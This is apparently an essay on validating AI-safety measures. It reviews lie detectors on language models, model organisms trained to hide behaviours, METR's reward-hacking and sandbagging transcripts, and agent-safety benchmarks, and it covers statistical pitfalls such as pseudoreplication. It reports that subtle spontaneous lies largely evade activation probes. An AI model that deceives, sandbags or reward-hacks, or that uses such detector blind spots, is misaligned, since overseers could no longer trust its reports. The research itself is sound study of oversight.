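*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In the test scenarios, an AI assistant knows a damaging fact and a user asks a question to which that fact is relevant. The model had been instructed to deceive the user in most of the deceptive responses, but not in the rest. With both kinds of deceptive response pooled, the detector's AUC was 0.94 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 for one with 70 billion.

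Spontaneous lies made up only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive responses in the test set, and 122 of the larger model's 2,928. The team evaluated instructed and spontaneous lies separately using a paired AUC, the probability that the detector scores a deceptive response as more deceptive than a truthful response to the same prompt. The paired AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for instructed lies. For spontaneous lies, it was 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.53 for the larger one, or 0.61 and 0.72 when the detector was trained on the model's own responses. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9 per cent of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2 per cent of the larger model's.

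The pooled AUC did not show this because it averages the AUCs for the two kinds of lie, weighted by the number of cases. Spontaneous lies were about 4 per cent of the larger model's total, so a detector that was perfect on instructed lies and no better than chance on spontaneous ones would still have scored 0.98.

In Elie and Coste's terms, this would be a bias and not only an effect. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's responses are lies and a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. An unflagged response has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a lie if the detector catches 90 per cent of lies, but a 4.6 per cent chance if it catches 9 per cent. In the second case, the absence of a flag gives almost no reassurance, because 5 per cent of all responses are lies anyway.

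Hollinsworth and colleagues do not regard the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle and misled by omission, euphemism, selective framing or invented detail. In one example, a religious leader asks a logistics assistant how well it has protected donation shipments, and an audit has found that explosives passed through undetected. The truthful and deceptive responses disclose this in nearly the same words, and the detector's scores for them differ by less than 0.01. The example is subtle, but it also raises the question of why the second response counts as deceptive. Even if subtlety does explain the missed lies, that should not reassure anyone who wants to use the detector on a model that nobody has told to lie.

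Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found a much smaller drop. Luikham gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scenarios that contained an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on its activations. Probes trained on instructed deception were perfect on new instructed cases, and the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 and an AUC of 0.92 on spontaneous ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of deceptive and honest responses classified correctly, so 0.5 is chance. Other probes classified responses as honest, omissions or fabrications. When trained on instructed cases, these probes correctly identified 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions and 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications.

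Probes trained on spontaneous deception and tested on instructed deception did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.98. Spontaneous cases may therefore be better for building an instrument as well as for testing it. However, Luikham studied only one model, and labelled instructed responses according to the instruction but used a judge model to label spontaneous ones.

The two studies found drops of different sizes in similar models, so researchers cannot reduce a staged result by a standard amount.

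### Lies instilled by training

Fine-tuned model organisms are a step further from direct instruction. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested four lie detectors on models prompted to lie about trivia and on 13 organisms fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. The Apollo probe reads activations while the model answers. The Did-You-Lie probe reads them while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied, and the unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 questions about other things. All three did much worse on the organisms:

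| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On the organisms, the Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest answers three times in four, as measured by its AUC, although its balanced accuracy was near chance at 0.52. By the AUC formula, the separation between lies and honest answers fell from 1.9 to 0.95 standard deviations. The best possible threshold would then give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, so roughly half the fall from 0.85 to 0.52 probably came from a threshold that no longer suited the data. Cooney and colleagues had set the thresholds so that each detector would flag 1 per cent of ordinary chatbot answers.

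Even on staged data, results can depend heavily on how the detection threshold is set. When the team corrected the way an earlier study's code set its threshold, the share of lies caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96 to 73 per cent.

The fourth detector was a judge model that read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82 on the organisms, against 0.95 and 0.97 on prompted lies by the two models they were made from. The 0.82 is partly an artefact of how the transcripts were selected. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite, and they checked this by reading the chain of thought. They discarded every transcript in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, then gave the judge the same reasoning to read, so the test excluded lies that left no trace there. If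 half of all lies leave no trace, and a judge catches 80 per cent of those that do and 10 per cent of those that don't, it catches 45 per cent overall, but the measured rate in this test would be 80 per cent.

Cooney and colleagues recognise that testing lie detectors on verified lies is circular. Proving that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection, so any set of verified lies favours detectors that work like the method used to verify them.

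### Doubts about model organisms

Skipping the verification of a model's beliefs is a problem because a model trained to deny something may have come to believe the denial, or may produce it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The developers of three families had checked only how their models behaved, and one of those teams wrote that its models probably did not think of themselves as underperforming on purpose.

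One organism was meant to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues tested this belief indirectly, with tasks such as translating a sentence into a language whose grammar marks the speaker's gender. An earlier team's version treated the user as a man 23 per cent of the time. The new organisms, which came in male and female versions, acted on the intended gender in 60 per cent of cases on one base model and 78 per cent on the other. Even a model with a firm belief would score below 100 per cent, because some tasks had acceptable answers that did not depend on gender.

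Asking a model about itself is not a reliable check. Llama 3.3 70B, on which many model organisms are based, generated answers claiming four traits for 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions before anyone had trained it to have them. For two newer Qwen models, the rate was at most 2.5 per cent.

Even an organism with the right belief may poorly represent a model that has learned to deceive by itself. Cooney and colleagues trained their organisms on transcripts from models that were following a system prompt, so the organisms probably still resemble prompted models. Deception could arise at other stages of training and leave different traces. The organisms are therefore a second kind of staged case. A drop in a detector's performance from prompted to trained lying shows that results from one staging method need not hold for another, but a detector that passed both tests could still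 fail on natural lies.

### Judges that read transcripts

Most rubrics depend on a judge that reads transcripts, not on activations, and there is less direct evidence about such judges. In October 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. It includes 103 natural cases of reward hacking, in which an agent tries to get around a task's rules, and 1,505 transcripts in which METR had prompted a model to behave in ways that resemble sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The best judge models reached an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent on benign runs, they caught 87 per cent of the reward hacking cases and 78 per cent of the sandbagging cases.

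The natural and staged sets contain different behaviours, so these figures do not show that natural cases are easier to detect. Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the agent's code, while some sandbagging appears only in the agent's reasoning or nowhere in the transcript. A fair comparison would need natural and staged cases of the same behaviour, but METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, and prompting models to reward-hack worked poorly.

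The natural cases may also be unusually easy to spot. METR found them through anomalous scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so it could easily have missed a subtle reward hack with a plausible score. Of the 8,229 runs it presumed benign without a manual review, METR expects about 6 per cent, or roughly 490, to be mislabelled. That is nearly five times the number of known reward hacks, though many of the mislabelled runs may involve milder behaviours. METR excluded the unreviewed runs from its AUC calculations, so these errors don't affect the results, but the missed cases remain untested.

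METR warns that the prompted examples in MALT are often obvious and that agents may be capable of subtler strategies. It considers a strong result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. All the sandbagging runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a judge may partly be detecting how that model follows instructions to sandbag.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* does not provide the missing comparison between staged and unprompted behaviour, although its audit of chatbots in mental-health conversations reports both an AUC of 0.98 and a correlation of 0.49 with clinicians. For the AUC, the researchers gave one chatbot, Grok-4, the rubric's description of a given item and asked it to write replies that would score either 1 or 10 on that item. All the cases therefore lay at the ends of the scale by design, and the judge assessed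 them against the same wording that had been used to produce them.

For the correlation, the researchers chose 375 chatbot turns spread fairly evenly across the judge's ten score levels. Two clinicians' ratings of the same turn correlated at only 0.41. This is roughly the reliability of one clinician's rating, so even a perfect judge would correlate with a single clinician's ratings at only about √0.41, or 0.64. Dividing the judge's correlation of 0.49 by 0.64 gives an estimate of about 0.77 for its correlation with the average of many clinicians.

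A judge with that correlation could produce very different AUCs, depending on how much the turns differ in severity. If scores and clinical opinion are jointly normal, its AUC would be about 0.95 for turns whose true severity differs by two standard deviations and about 0.66 for turns that differ by half a standard deviation. The 0.98 and the 0.49 could therefore come from the same judge doing equally well in both tests. The 0.77 may also be too high for ordinary use, because the study sampled evenly across the score levels, which probably gave it more spread than real conversations have, and by the range formula less spread means a lower correlation.

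### Finding out why a result dropped

A rubric may do worse on natural cases than on staged ones because the good and bad cases differ less, because the behaviour is of a different kind, or because the labels are wrong. A team needs to know which, because each problem needs a different fix.

The labels are the first thing to check, because when a behaviour is rare, false positives can make up a large share of the cases labelled bad. Suppose a model lies in 5 per cent of its unprompted responses, and a labeller catches 90 per cent of the lies but wrongly marks 5 per cent of honest responses as lies. Of every 1,000 responses, the labeller then marks 45 lies and about 48 honest responses as lies, so more than half of the responses labelled as lies are honest. When the model is instructed to lie, nearly every response is deceptive, so the same labeller has few honest responses to mislabel.

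If a share a of the bad labels and a share b of the good labels are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the scores, an instrument with a true AUC of A will appear to have

0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − a − b)

If half the samples labelled as bad behaviour were labelled wrongly, a perfect instrument would score 0.75. Cooney and colleagues found a possible case in Liars' Bench, a published set of tests for lie detectors. In one part, a model's wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics count as lies if the model answered correctly under harmless framings. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the official answers, and its output conflicted with them in 34 per cent of the samples marked as lies. If all of those samples were really honest and every other label was right, a perfect detector would score only 0.83.

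To test this explanation, the team should have people who don't know the scores or the prompts relabel the natural cases, then recompute the AUC. Label errors could explain part of Hollinsworth and colleagues' result but probably not all of it, because about three-quarters of the spontaneous "lies" would have to be honest to pull an AUC of 0.95 down to 0.61. In a separate check, the team changed the judge's instructions and got different labels for 27 of 200 responses from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. A human reviewer called 9 of those 27 deceptive, 11 truthful and 7 ambiguous.

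If the differences are only smaller, the AUC should rise with severity in both sets, and mild staged cases should be about as hard to detect as mild natural ones. Checking this requires enough mild staged cases to compare, and severity ratings from people who don't know which cases were staged. The two doses in the experiment on police examiners were the equivalent of mild and severe cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues' explanation that the missed lies were subtle is plausible, but it is based on reading examples, and severity ratings would test it properly.

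A performance gap between staged and natural cases of equal severity suggests that they involve different kinds of behaviour. So does finding that an instrument built on natural cases beats the original on the same labels. Luikham's probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUC of 0.98 on spontaneous cases, compared with 0.92 for the best probe trained on instructed deception. Random label errors would limit both probes equally, and an AUC of 0.98 is possible only if the label error rates a and b add up to less than about 4 per cent. This suggests that spontaneous deception was detectable, but that training on instructed cases had led the other probe to rely partly on the wrong features. The better probe may instead have learned the labeller's habits, since Luikham found that the judge sometimes counted an omission just because a response left out details the user didn't need.

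Researchers can also change one thing at a time, as Cooney and colleagues did with the model organism trained to conceal the user's gender. They used a system prompt to produce the same behaviour in an ordinary model. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored near chance, at 0.50 and 0.51, so the behaviour itself was enough to make them fail. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the trained version. They tested only one behaviour on one base model, but the design would suit a rubric well. The rubric equivalent of retraining a probe is to rewrite the items after reading half the natural cases, then test them on the other half.

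### When natural cases are few

Researchers stage behaviour because natural cases are too rare to test on, but that rarity doesn't make staged results apply to natural cases. Medical researchers make the same argument from rarity. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, used a case-control design to evaluate hearing tests for children starting school because so few children had the condition. They note that such designs are not recommended as a main evaluation, except at the very beginning.

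Even a small natural sample can show that a rubric performs worse on natural cases than on staged ones. Suppose a team has 30 unrelated natural cases and 1,000 ordinary transcripts, and the rubric's AUC is 0.65. The 95 per cent interval, about 0.54 to 0.76, is wide but excludes the 0.95 that the team saw on staged cases. If the rubric flags only 3 of the 30, the interval for its sensitivity is roughly 3 to 26 per cent. With only 30 cases, someone can also read every one to see what the rubric missed.

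A sample of 30 unprompted cases gives only weak support for a good result. A rubric that catches all 30 could still be missing nearly one case in ten, and the sample can't show how the rubric performs on kinds of misbehaviour it doesn't contain. It is also too small to distinguish an AUC of 0.70 from one of 0.75. Even with METR's 103 natural reward hacks, the interval for one judge model's AUC ran from 0.79 to 0.89.

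The team's method of finding cases matters as much as the number it finds. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* points out that doctors decide whom to send for a definitive test partly based on earlier results, so patients with a confirmed diagnosis are a biased sample. A team that reads only the transcripts its rubric flagged will never see the cases the rubric missed, and will conclude that there are none. User complaints, failed software tests and a random sample of unflagged transcripts are better places to look for cases.

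The same article notes that when cases and controls come from a population of unknown size, researchers can't work out how likely a person with a positive result is to be ill. A team with access to logs can avoid this by drawing both groups from the same traffic and recording how much of it they sampled. Suppose 10,000 logged transcripts contain 30 bad ones, and the team scores those 30 and a random 300 of the others. The rubric flags 15 of the bad transcripts and 6 of the good ones, so 71 per cent of the flags in the study are correct. At the same rates, the rubric would flag about 200 good transcripts in the full logs, and only about 7 per cent of all its flags would be correct.

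## How many independent observations a study has

Thirty unrelated natural cases provide thirty independent observations, but transcripts from designed conditions are rarely unrelated. In the imagined study of a coding agent, the team collected 200 transcripts with each of five system prompts, so any quirk in a prompt's wording affects all 200 of its transcripts. The 1,000 transcripts therefore provide only five independent observations for a claim about prompts, such as "prompts that raise this item's score also reduce harm".

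Counting 1,000 here is a mistake that ecologists call pseudoreplication. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) defines it as testing for a treatment effect when the researcher has not repeated the treatment (however many samples there are) or when the repeats are not independent. Hurlbert checked 176 experimental studies and found the error in 27 per cent of them, and in 48 per cent of those that used statistical tests.

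In one of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different speeds at depths of 1 and 10 metres in a lake, and sinks eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significant difference between the two sets of bags shows only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Likewise, if a rubric study generates 200 transcripts per condition from a single prompt, a significant difference between conditions shows only that the two prompts differ.

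The error is easy to make when data take little effort to generate. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes students who simulate a million network packets in one run and report a sample size of a million, even though they have one experimental unit observed a million times. The error can also occur within a single transcript. Safety classifiers often score each message separately, and *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that researchers typically analyse those messages as independent rows, although consecutive turns of a conversation depend on each other.

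Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, separates the unit of observation, which is usually one response, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing the researcher independently sampled or manipulated. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion, so it depends on the claim:

| Claim | Unit of analysis | Number in the imagined study |
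|---|---|---|
| Under the strict prompt, low-scoring transcripts contain more harm | Transcript | 200 |
| The strict prompt produces less harm than the prompt with no mention of safety | Transcript | 400 |
| Prompts with higher average scores produce less harm | Prompt | 5 |
| Models with higher average scores do less harm | Model | 1 |

### What 1,000 transcripts are worth

How much the number of transcripts overstates the evidence depends on how alike the transcripts within a condition are. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this as the variance between conditions divided by the total variance, between and within. It is 0 if transcripts under the same prompt are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. Medical researchers need it for trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment, because patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. *Intra-cluster correlation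 coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the usual formula for the resulting loss, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With m = 200 transcripts per condition and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 100.5, so 1,000 transcripts give about as much information as 10 independent ones for estimating the average rate of harm across prompts of this kind. A standard error that ignores the clustering is too small by a factor of √100.5, or about 10.

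An ICC of 0.5 is close to the figure for the imagined study. The variance of its harm verdicts is about 0.083 between the five prompts and 0.093 within them, so the ICC is 0.47. It is this high mostly because the study stages extreme behaviour. If the team keeps only the three prompts that neither pressure the agent nor tell it to misbehave, the ICC drops to about 0.015, and the remaining 600 transcripts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. Both numbers are rough estimates because they come from only three prompts.

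Collecting more transcripts per prompt barely helps. With five conditions and an ICC of 0.5, the transcripts can never be equivalent to more than 10 independent ones, and collecting 10,000 instead of 1,000 would raise the equivalent number only from 9.95 to 9.995. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a similar calculation by another researcher, in which asking each question 20 times instead of once raised the generalizability coefficient, a measure of reliability with a maximum of 1, only from 0.347 to 0.365.

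### Intervals and tests with five conditions

The design effect applies to averages. For the correlation of 0.90 across the five condition averages, the team can use a method of Ronald Fisher's. It converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which is roughly normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.90 and n = 5, z is 1.47 and its standard error is 0.71, so the 95 per cent interval for z runs from 0.09 to 2.86. Converted back to correlations, that is 0.09 to 0.99. If the team had wrongly entered n = 1,000, the interval would have been 0.89 to 0.91.

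With five conditions, a correlation must be above 0.88 or below −0.88 to be significant at the two-sided 5 per cent level. Even if the score and the outcome are unrelated, about 39 per cent of such studies will produce a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Without the condition that includes the instruction to misbehave, the correlation is 0.72 across four conditions, with a confidence interval from −0.78 to 0.99. This interval can't be calculated for three conditions, because the formula would divide by zero.

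These calculations assume that the condition averages are a random sample from a roughly normal population. Five prompts that a researcher picked to range from strict to reckless don't meet that assumption, so even the wide interval of 0.09 to 0.99 is probably optimistic for prompts in general.

An exact permutation test does not assume normality. The researcher ranks the conditions on both measurements, lists every possible ordering of the outcomes, and counts how many correlate with the scores at least as strongly as the observed ordering, in either direction. Five conditions have 120 orderings. Only two of these, perfect agreement and perfect reversal, give the strongest possible correlation, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/120, or 0.017. Four conditions have 24 orderings, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/24, or 0.083, and no result can be significant at the 5 per cent level.

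The imagined study also falls short of significance at the 0.05 level. Its Spearman correlation is 0.90, and 10 of the 120 possible orderings give a correlation at least that strong in either direction, so the p-value is 0.083. The usual test of the Pearson correlation gives 0.037 for the same data, largely because the instruction to misbehave lies far from the other prompts, which raises the Pearson correlation.

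More computing power can't lower this floor on the p-value, because a team with five conditions has already tried every possible ordering. In studies with many units, researchers usually try a random sample of orderings, and the size of that sample sets a separate floor, which they can lower by trying more. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that a p-value of 0.0001 from 10,000 random orderings is the test's limit of resolution, not an estimate.

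The permutation test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the score and the outcome were unrelated, every pairing of the outcomes with the scores would be equally likely. Suppose a team's six prompts are three originals and a paraphrase of each. Each paraphrase will probably get nearly the same score and outcome as its original, so many of the 720 possible orderings of the outcomes would be very unlikely. If the team treats all six prompts as exchangeable, the smallest possible p-value is 2/720, or 0.003. If it keeps each pair together, only six orderings remain and the smallest possible p-value is 2/6, or 0.33.

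### Between and within conditions

A correlation across all 1,000 transcripts mixes two relations. One holds between the condition averages, and the other holds among transcripts collected under the same prompt. An exact identity separates them:

r_pooled = η_x η_y r_between + √(1 − η_x²) √(1 − η_y²) r_within

The correlation ratio η_x is the square root of the share of the score's variance that lies between conditions, and η_y is the same quantity for the outcome. The between-condition correlation weights each condition by its number of transcripts. For the within-condition correlation, the researcher subtracts each condition's average score and average outcome from those of its transcripts, then correlates the differences.

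Suppose an item's scores are uncorrelated with the outcome among transcripts from the same prompt, so r_within is 0. Suppose also that the choice of prompt accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in the score and 49 per cent in the outcome (correlation ratios of 0.8 and 0.7), and that the condition averages correlate at 0.95. The pooled correlation is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.53. A team could use the same data to truthfully report a correlation of 0.95 between condition averages, 0.53 across all transcripts, or 0 within prompts.

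The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which a reckless prompt changed both the cautious wording and the harm. It had only two conditions, and two points always lie on a line, so r_between is 1. The correlation ratios are 0.80 and 0.76, and their product is the pooled correlation of 0.61.

The two relations can have opposite signs. Prompts that make an agent ask more questions may lead to less harm on average. Under any one prompt, though, the agent may ask mostly when the task is dangerous, so the transcripts with questions contain more harm. If r_within were −0.2 in the example with correlation ratios of 0.8 and 0.7, the pooled correlation would still be 0.45.

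Robinson described this problem in sociology in 1950, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, criticising the many researchers who drew conclusions about people from averages for areas. In the 1930 US census, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals. The correlation between the percentages of residents who were Black and who were illiterate was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across nine large regions. Immigrants were somewhat more likely than others to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.118 across individuals), but regions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy (−0.619).

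Robinson also showed why merging small areas into larger ones usually raises the correlation. The same should happen when a rubric team combines ten similar prompts into five groups before correlating the averages.

Robinson correctly concluded that group correlations can't stand in for individual ones, but group correlations can still be useful. In a reanalysis of Robinson's data reported by Harvard Medical School, S. V. Subramanian, Nancy Krieger and colleagues argued that individual correlations can also mislead when they ignore where people live, and that researchers need both levels.

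The right correlation depends on how the rubric will be used. A team choosing between models or prompts needs the between-condition correlation, computed across many models or prompts, while a team flagging dangerous transcripts from a single deployed agent needs the within-condition correlation. The pooled correlation describes how well the score would work on traffic that mixes these five prompts equally, which hardly any product has.

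The imagined study measures the within-condition correlation much more precisely than the between-condition correlation. A thousand transcripts estimate the within-condition correlation to within about 0.06 either way if it is near zero, while the interval for the between-condition correlation covers almost every positive value. However, 180 of the 200 harmful transcripts come from the two worst prompts, so the within-condition figure mostly describes how the item works under pressure and instructed misbehaviour. The strict prompt produced only two harmful transcripts, far too few to show whether the item can detect harm there.

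### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

When researchers compare models, each model is one observation, and few studies include many models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and recorded how the benchmarks' correlations changed as they added models.

In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of agents at work and judges whether each is unsafe. The team scored models by the share of harmless records they correctly called harmless. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model carries out. The rank correlation between the two safety scores was +0.02 across 18 models, although an earlier result of −0.64 across seven models had looked like a trade-off.

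A rough Fisher interval for the first result would have run from −0.94 to 0.22, so the result from seven models was not good evidence of a trade-off. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven models from the 18 and found a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value a quarter of the time. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would produce a correlation that large about as often.

Eighteen models are also too few to settle the question, since the rough interval around the estimate of +0.02 runs from −0.45 to 0.48. The models come from eight developers, and when the team left out one developer at a time, the estimate ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. Models from the same developer probably share training data and methods, so the 18 models may amount to fewer than 18 independent observations.

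Wang and colleagues estimated each benchmark's reliability by splitting its items into random halves, correlating the models' scores on the two halves, and adjusting the correlation for the full number of items. The reliability was 0.99 for the R-Judge measure and 0.96 for AgentHarm. Noisy scores therefore did not cause the uncertainty about how the two benchmarks are related across models, and more test items would have made almost no difference to it.

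The correlation between R-Judge's measure and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell further, from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20. The usual 95% confidence interval for the nine models runs from about 0.43 to 0.97, so it would not have led readers to expect a value as low as 0.16. That interval accounts for chance variation when models are drawn at random from one population, but researchers seldom choose their first nine models that way.

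The strongest link the audit found was between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for general knowledge. Treating the models as independent gives an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. When the team instead resampled whole developers, keeping each developer's models together, the interval was wider, from 0.17 to 0.97. This wider interval still excludes zero, so the link is probably real, although both tests score the same kind of behaviour.

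Each developer has too few models to interpret the correlations within it. The correlation between general knowledge and safety in scenarios with an incentive to blackmail or leak information was −1.00 among four Mistral models and +0.71 among five Anthropic models. With four models, even a correlation of −1.00 has an exact p-value of 0.083. The team also compared developers with one another but did not calculate a p-value by shuffling the developers' names, because those labels are not exchangeable across models.

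Some of the audit's results looked much more stable. General knowledge correlated +0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks and −0.41 with safety in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and the difference between these correlations had the same sign in every random set of ten models that the team drew from its 20. But redrawing from the same 20 models can't show what other models would do. When Wang and colleagues added 19 newer models, the correlation between knowledge and safety in those scenarios weakened from −0.44 across 21 models to −0.16 across 40. The change could be due to chance, and they did not repeat the customer-service tasks, so it is unknown whether the difference between the correlations would hold.

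### Conditions as a sample from a wider set

A claim about "pressure" covers many more prompts than the one a team wrote. Herbert Clark made this point about words in 1973. If people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, the difference may be specific to those 40 words, and testing more readers won't show whether it holds for nouns and verbs in general. Clark called overlooking this problem the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny extended the point to the stimuli used in social psychology in 2012, and Tal Yarkoni later argued that psychologists routinely generalize to more stimuli, tasks and settings than their statistics justify. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies Clark's idea to a mathematics benchmark for language models.

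Statisticians handle this by treating conditions as random effects, which means modelling them as draws from a population with its own variance. The average over k conditions with m transcripts each then has the variance

σ²_conditions/k + σ²_transcripts/(km)

Collecting more transcripts under the same prompt wording doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of wording. Suppose prompts that press an agent to finish a task lead to harm in 20 per cent of transcripts on average, but the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. A team that collects 200 transcripts under one wording estimates the average with a standard error of about 10 points. Dividing the same 200 transcripts equally among ten wordings reduces the standard error to about 4 points.

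Taking only one output per prompt is also a mistake. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who do this confuse the effect of the prompt with random variation between outputs, and may overestimate how much prompts matter.

Mixed-effects models estimate both variances from the data. When the clusters are AI models, Lin suggests including at least about 20 for a stable estimate. Lin also notes that when the clusters are equal in size, a simple analysis of the cluster averages is equivalent.

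Cluster-robust standard errors are a popular alternative. They allow any pattern of dependence within a cluster and estimate uncertainty from how much the errors vary from cluster to cluster. But *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, explains that they assume independence between clusters and that their justification is asymptotic. In the usual theory, this means the number of clusters must be large.

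With five conditions, the method understates uncertainty in two ways. Fitting a line to five points pulls the line towards them, so the residuals are smaller than the true errors and the standard error comes out too low. A standard error based on so few points also varies a lot from sample to sample, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small. If the errors are normally distributed, the right multiplier for a line fitted to five points is 3.18. Using 1.96 would produce false positives about 14 per cent of the time instead of 5, even if the variance estimate were correct on average.

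Economists disagree about how many clusters are enough. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) collects rules of thumb ranging from 20 equal-sized clusters to 50, with more needed when sizes differ. Didenko and colleagues put the false-alarm rate at 8 to 12 per cent for panels of 11 to 20 models. Lin recommends corrected versions of the method when there are few clusters, but regards results from fewer than about five models as essentially descriptive and limited to the models tested.

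None of these methods makes hand-picked conditions representative. A mixed model fitted to five prompts that a team chose for being extreme will still estimate a variance for a population of prompts, but that population doesn't resemble what customers write.

### When transcripts are the right unit

Many useful claims concern only the conditions in the study. Suppose a company has to choose between the strict prompt and the one that does not mention safety before shipping its coding agent. With 200 transcripts for each prompt, 99 per cent had no harmful action under the strict prompt and 94 per cent had none under the other. The difference is 5 points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 9. Counting each transcript as an independent observation is correct here because the company doesn't care about other prompts. Reducing each prompt to a single average would leave the company with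 two numbers and no measure of uncertainty.

Hurlbert's definition of pseudoreplication allows for this. The researcher could legitimately test the bags of leaves if they concluded only that two spots in the lake differed. The error is using that test to support a broader claim. In a reply to a critic twenty years later, Hurlbert added that some experiments without repeated treatments permit valid tests of treatment effects. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar principle from econometrics, that the need to cluster depends on how the researcher sampled the units and assigned the treatments, not just on whether observations in a group resemble each other.

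The transcripts must still be independent of each other under a given prompt. Lin accepts that repeated single-turn responses, each in a fresh context with the same prompt and settings, may be independent draws from one model. That accounts for randomness in the model but not for the choice of tasks. If the company's 200 transcripts are ten attempts at each of 20 coding tasks, and the ICC within a task is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. For a claim about coding tasks in general, the 200 transcripts then provide about as much information as 54 independent ones.

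A study's results can depend heavily on which tasks or questions it uses. In emergent misalignment, training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave on unrelated topics. Nadaf recalls that the researchers who discovered this effect found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6 per cent on a set of 48. Sampling thousands more answers to the same eight questions would not have revealed the lower figure. Nadaf's own experiments use the question as the unit of inference, with up to 50 responses drawn for each.

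The company can recover some of the lost precision by testing both prompts on the same 20 tasks and comparing the rates of harm task by task. Some tasks are riskier than others under any prompt, and taking the difference within each task removes much of that variation.

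## When one judge scores both the rubric and the outcome

Adding prompts and tasks gives a study more independent observations, but the two measurements of each observation can still depend on each other. In the imagined study of a coding agent, one language model produced both the item scores and the verdicts on harm. If that judge penalizes a curt tone, it will tend to give curt transcripts low item scores and call their actions harmful, so scores and verdicts will vary together even if tone has nothing to do with safety. Shared-judge variance is the variation that the two measurements have in common only because the same judge produced both.

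### Halo and method variance

Psychologists first noticed this in human raters. In 1920 Edward Thorndike argued that a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices was implausibly high. The usual explanation is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences the rating of each quality.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) point out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that Thorndike was relying on common sense. Perhaps intelligent teachers really do have better voices. To find out, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulate all the correlations. If two traits correlate more strongly when measured by the same method than by different methods, the shared method probably explains the difference, provided that the measures are about equally reliable.

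In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The word test was unreliable, so this correlation could have reached only about 0.48 even if both methods measured the same trait, but 0.13 is still far below that. The ratings seem to have mostly measured how much the children liked each other.

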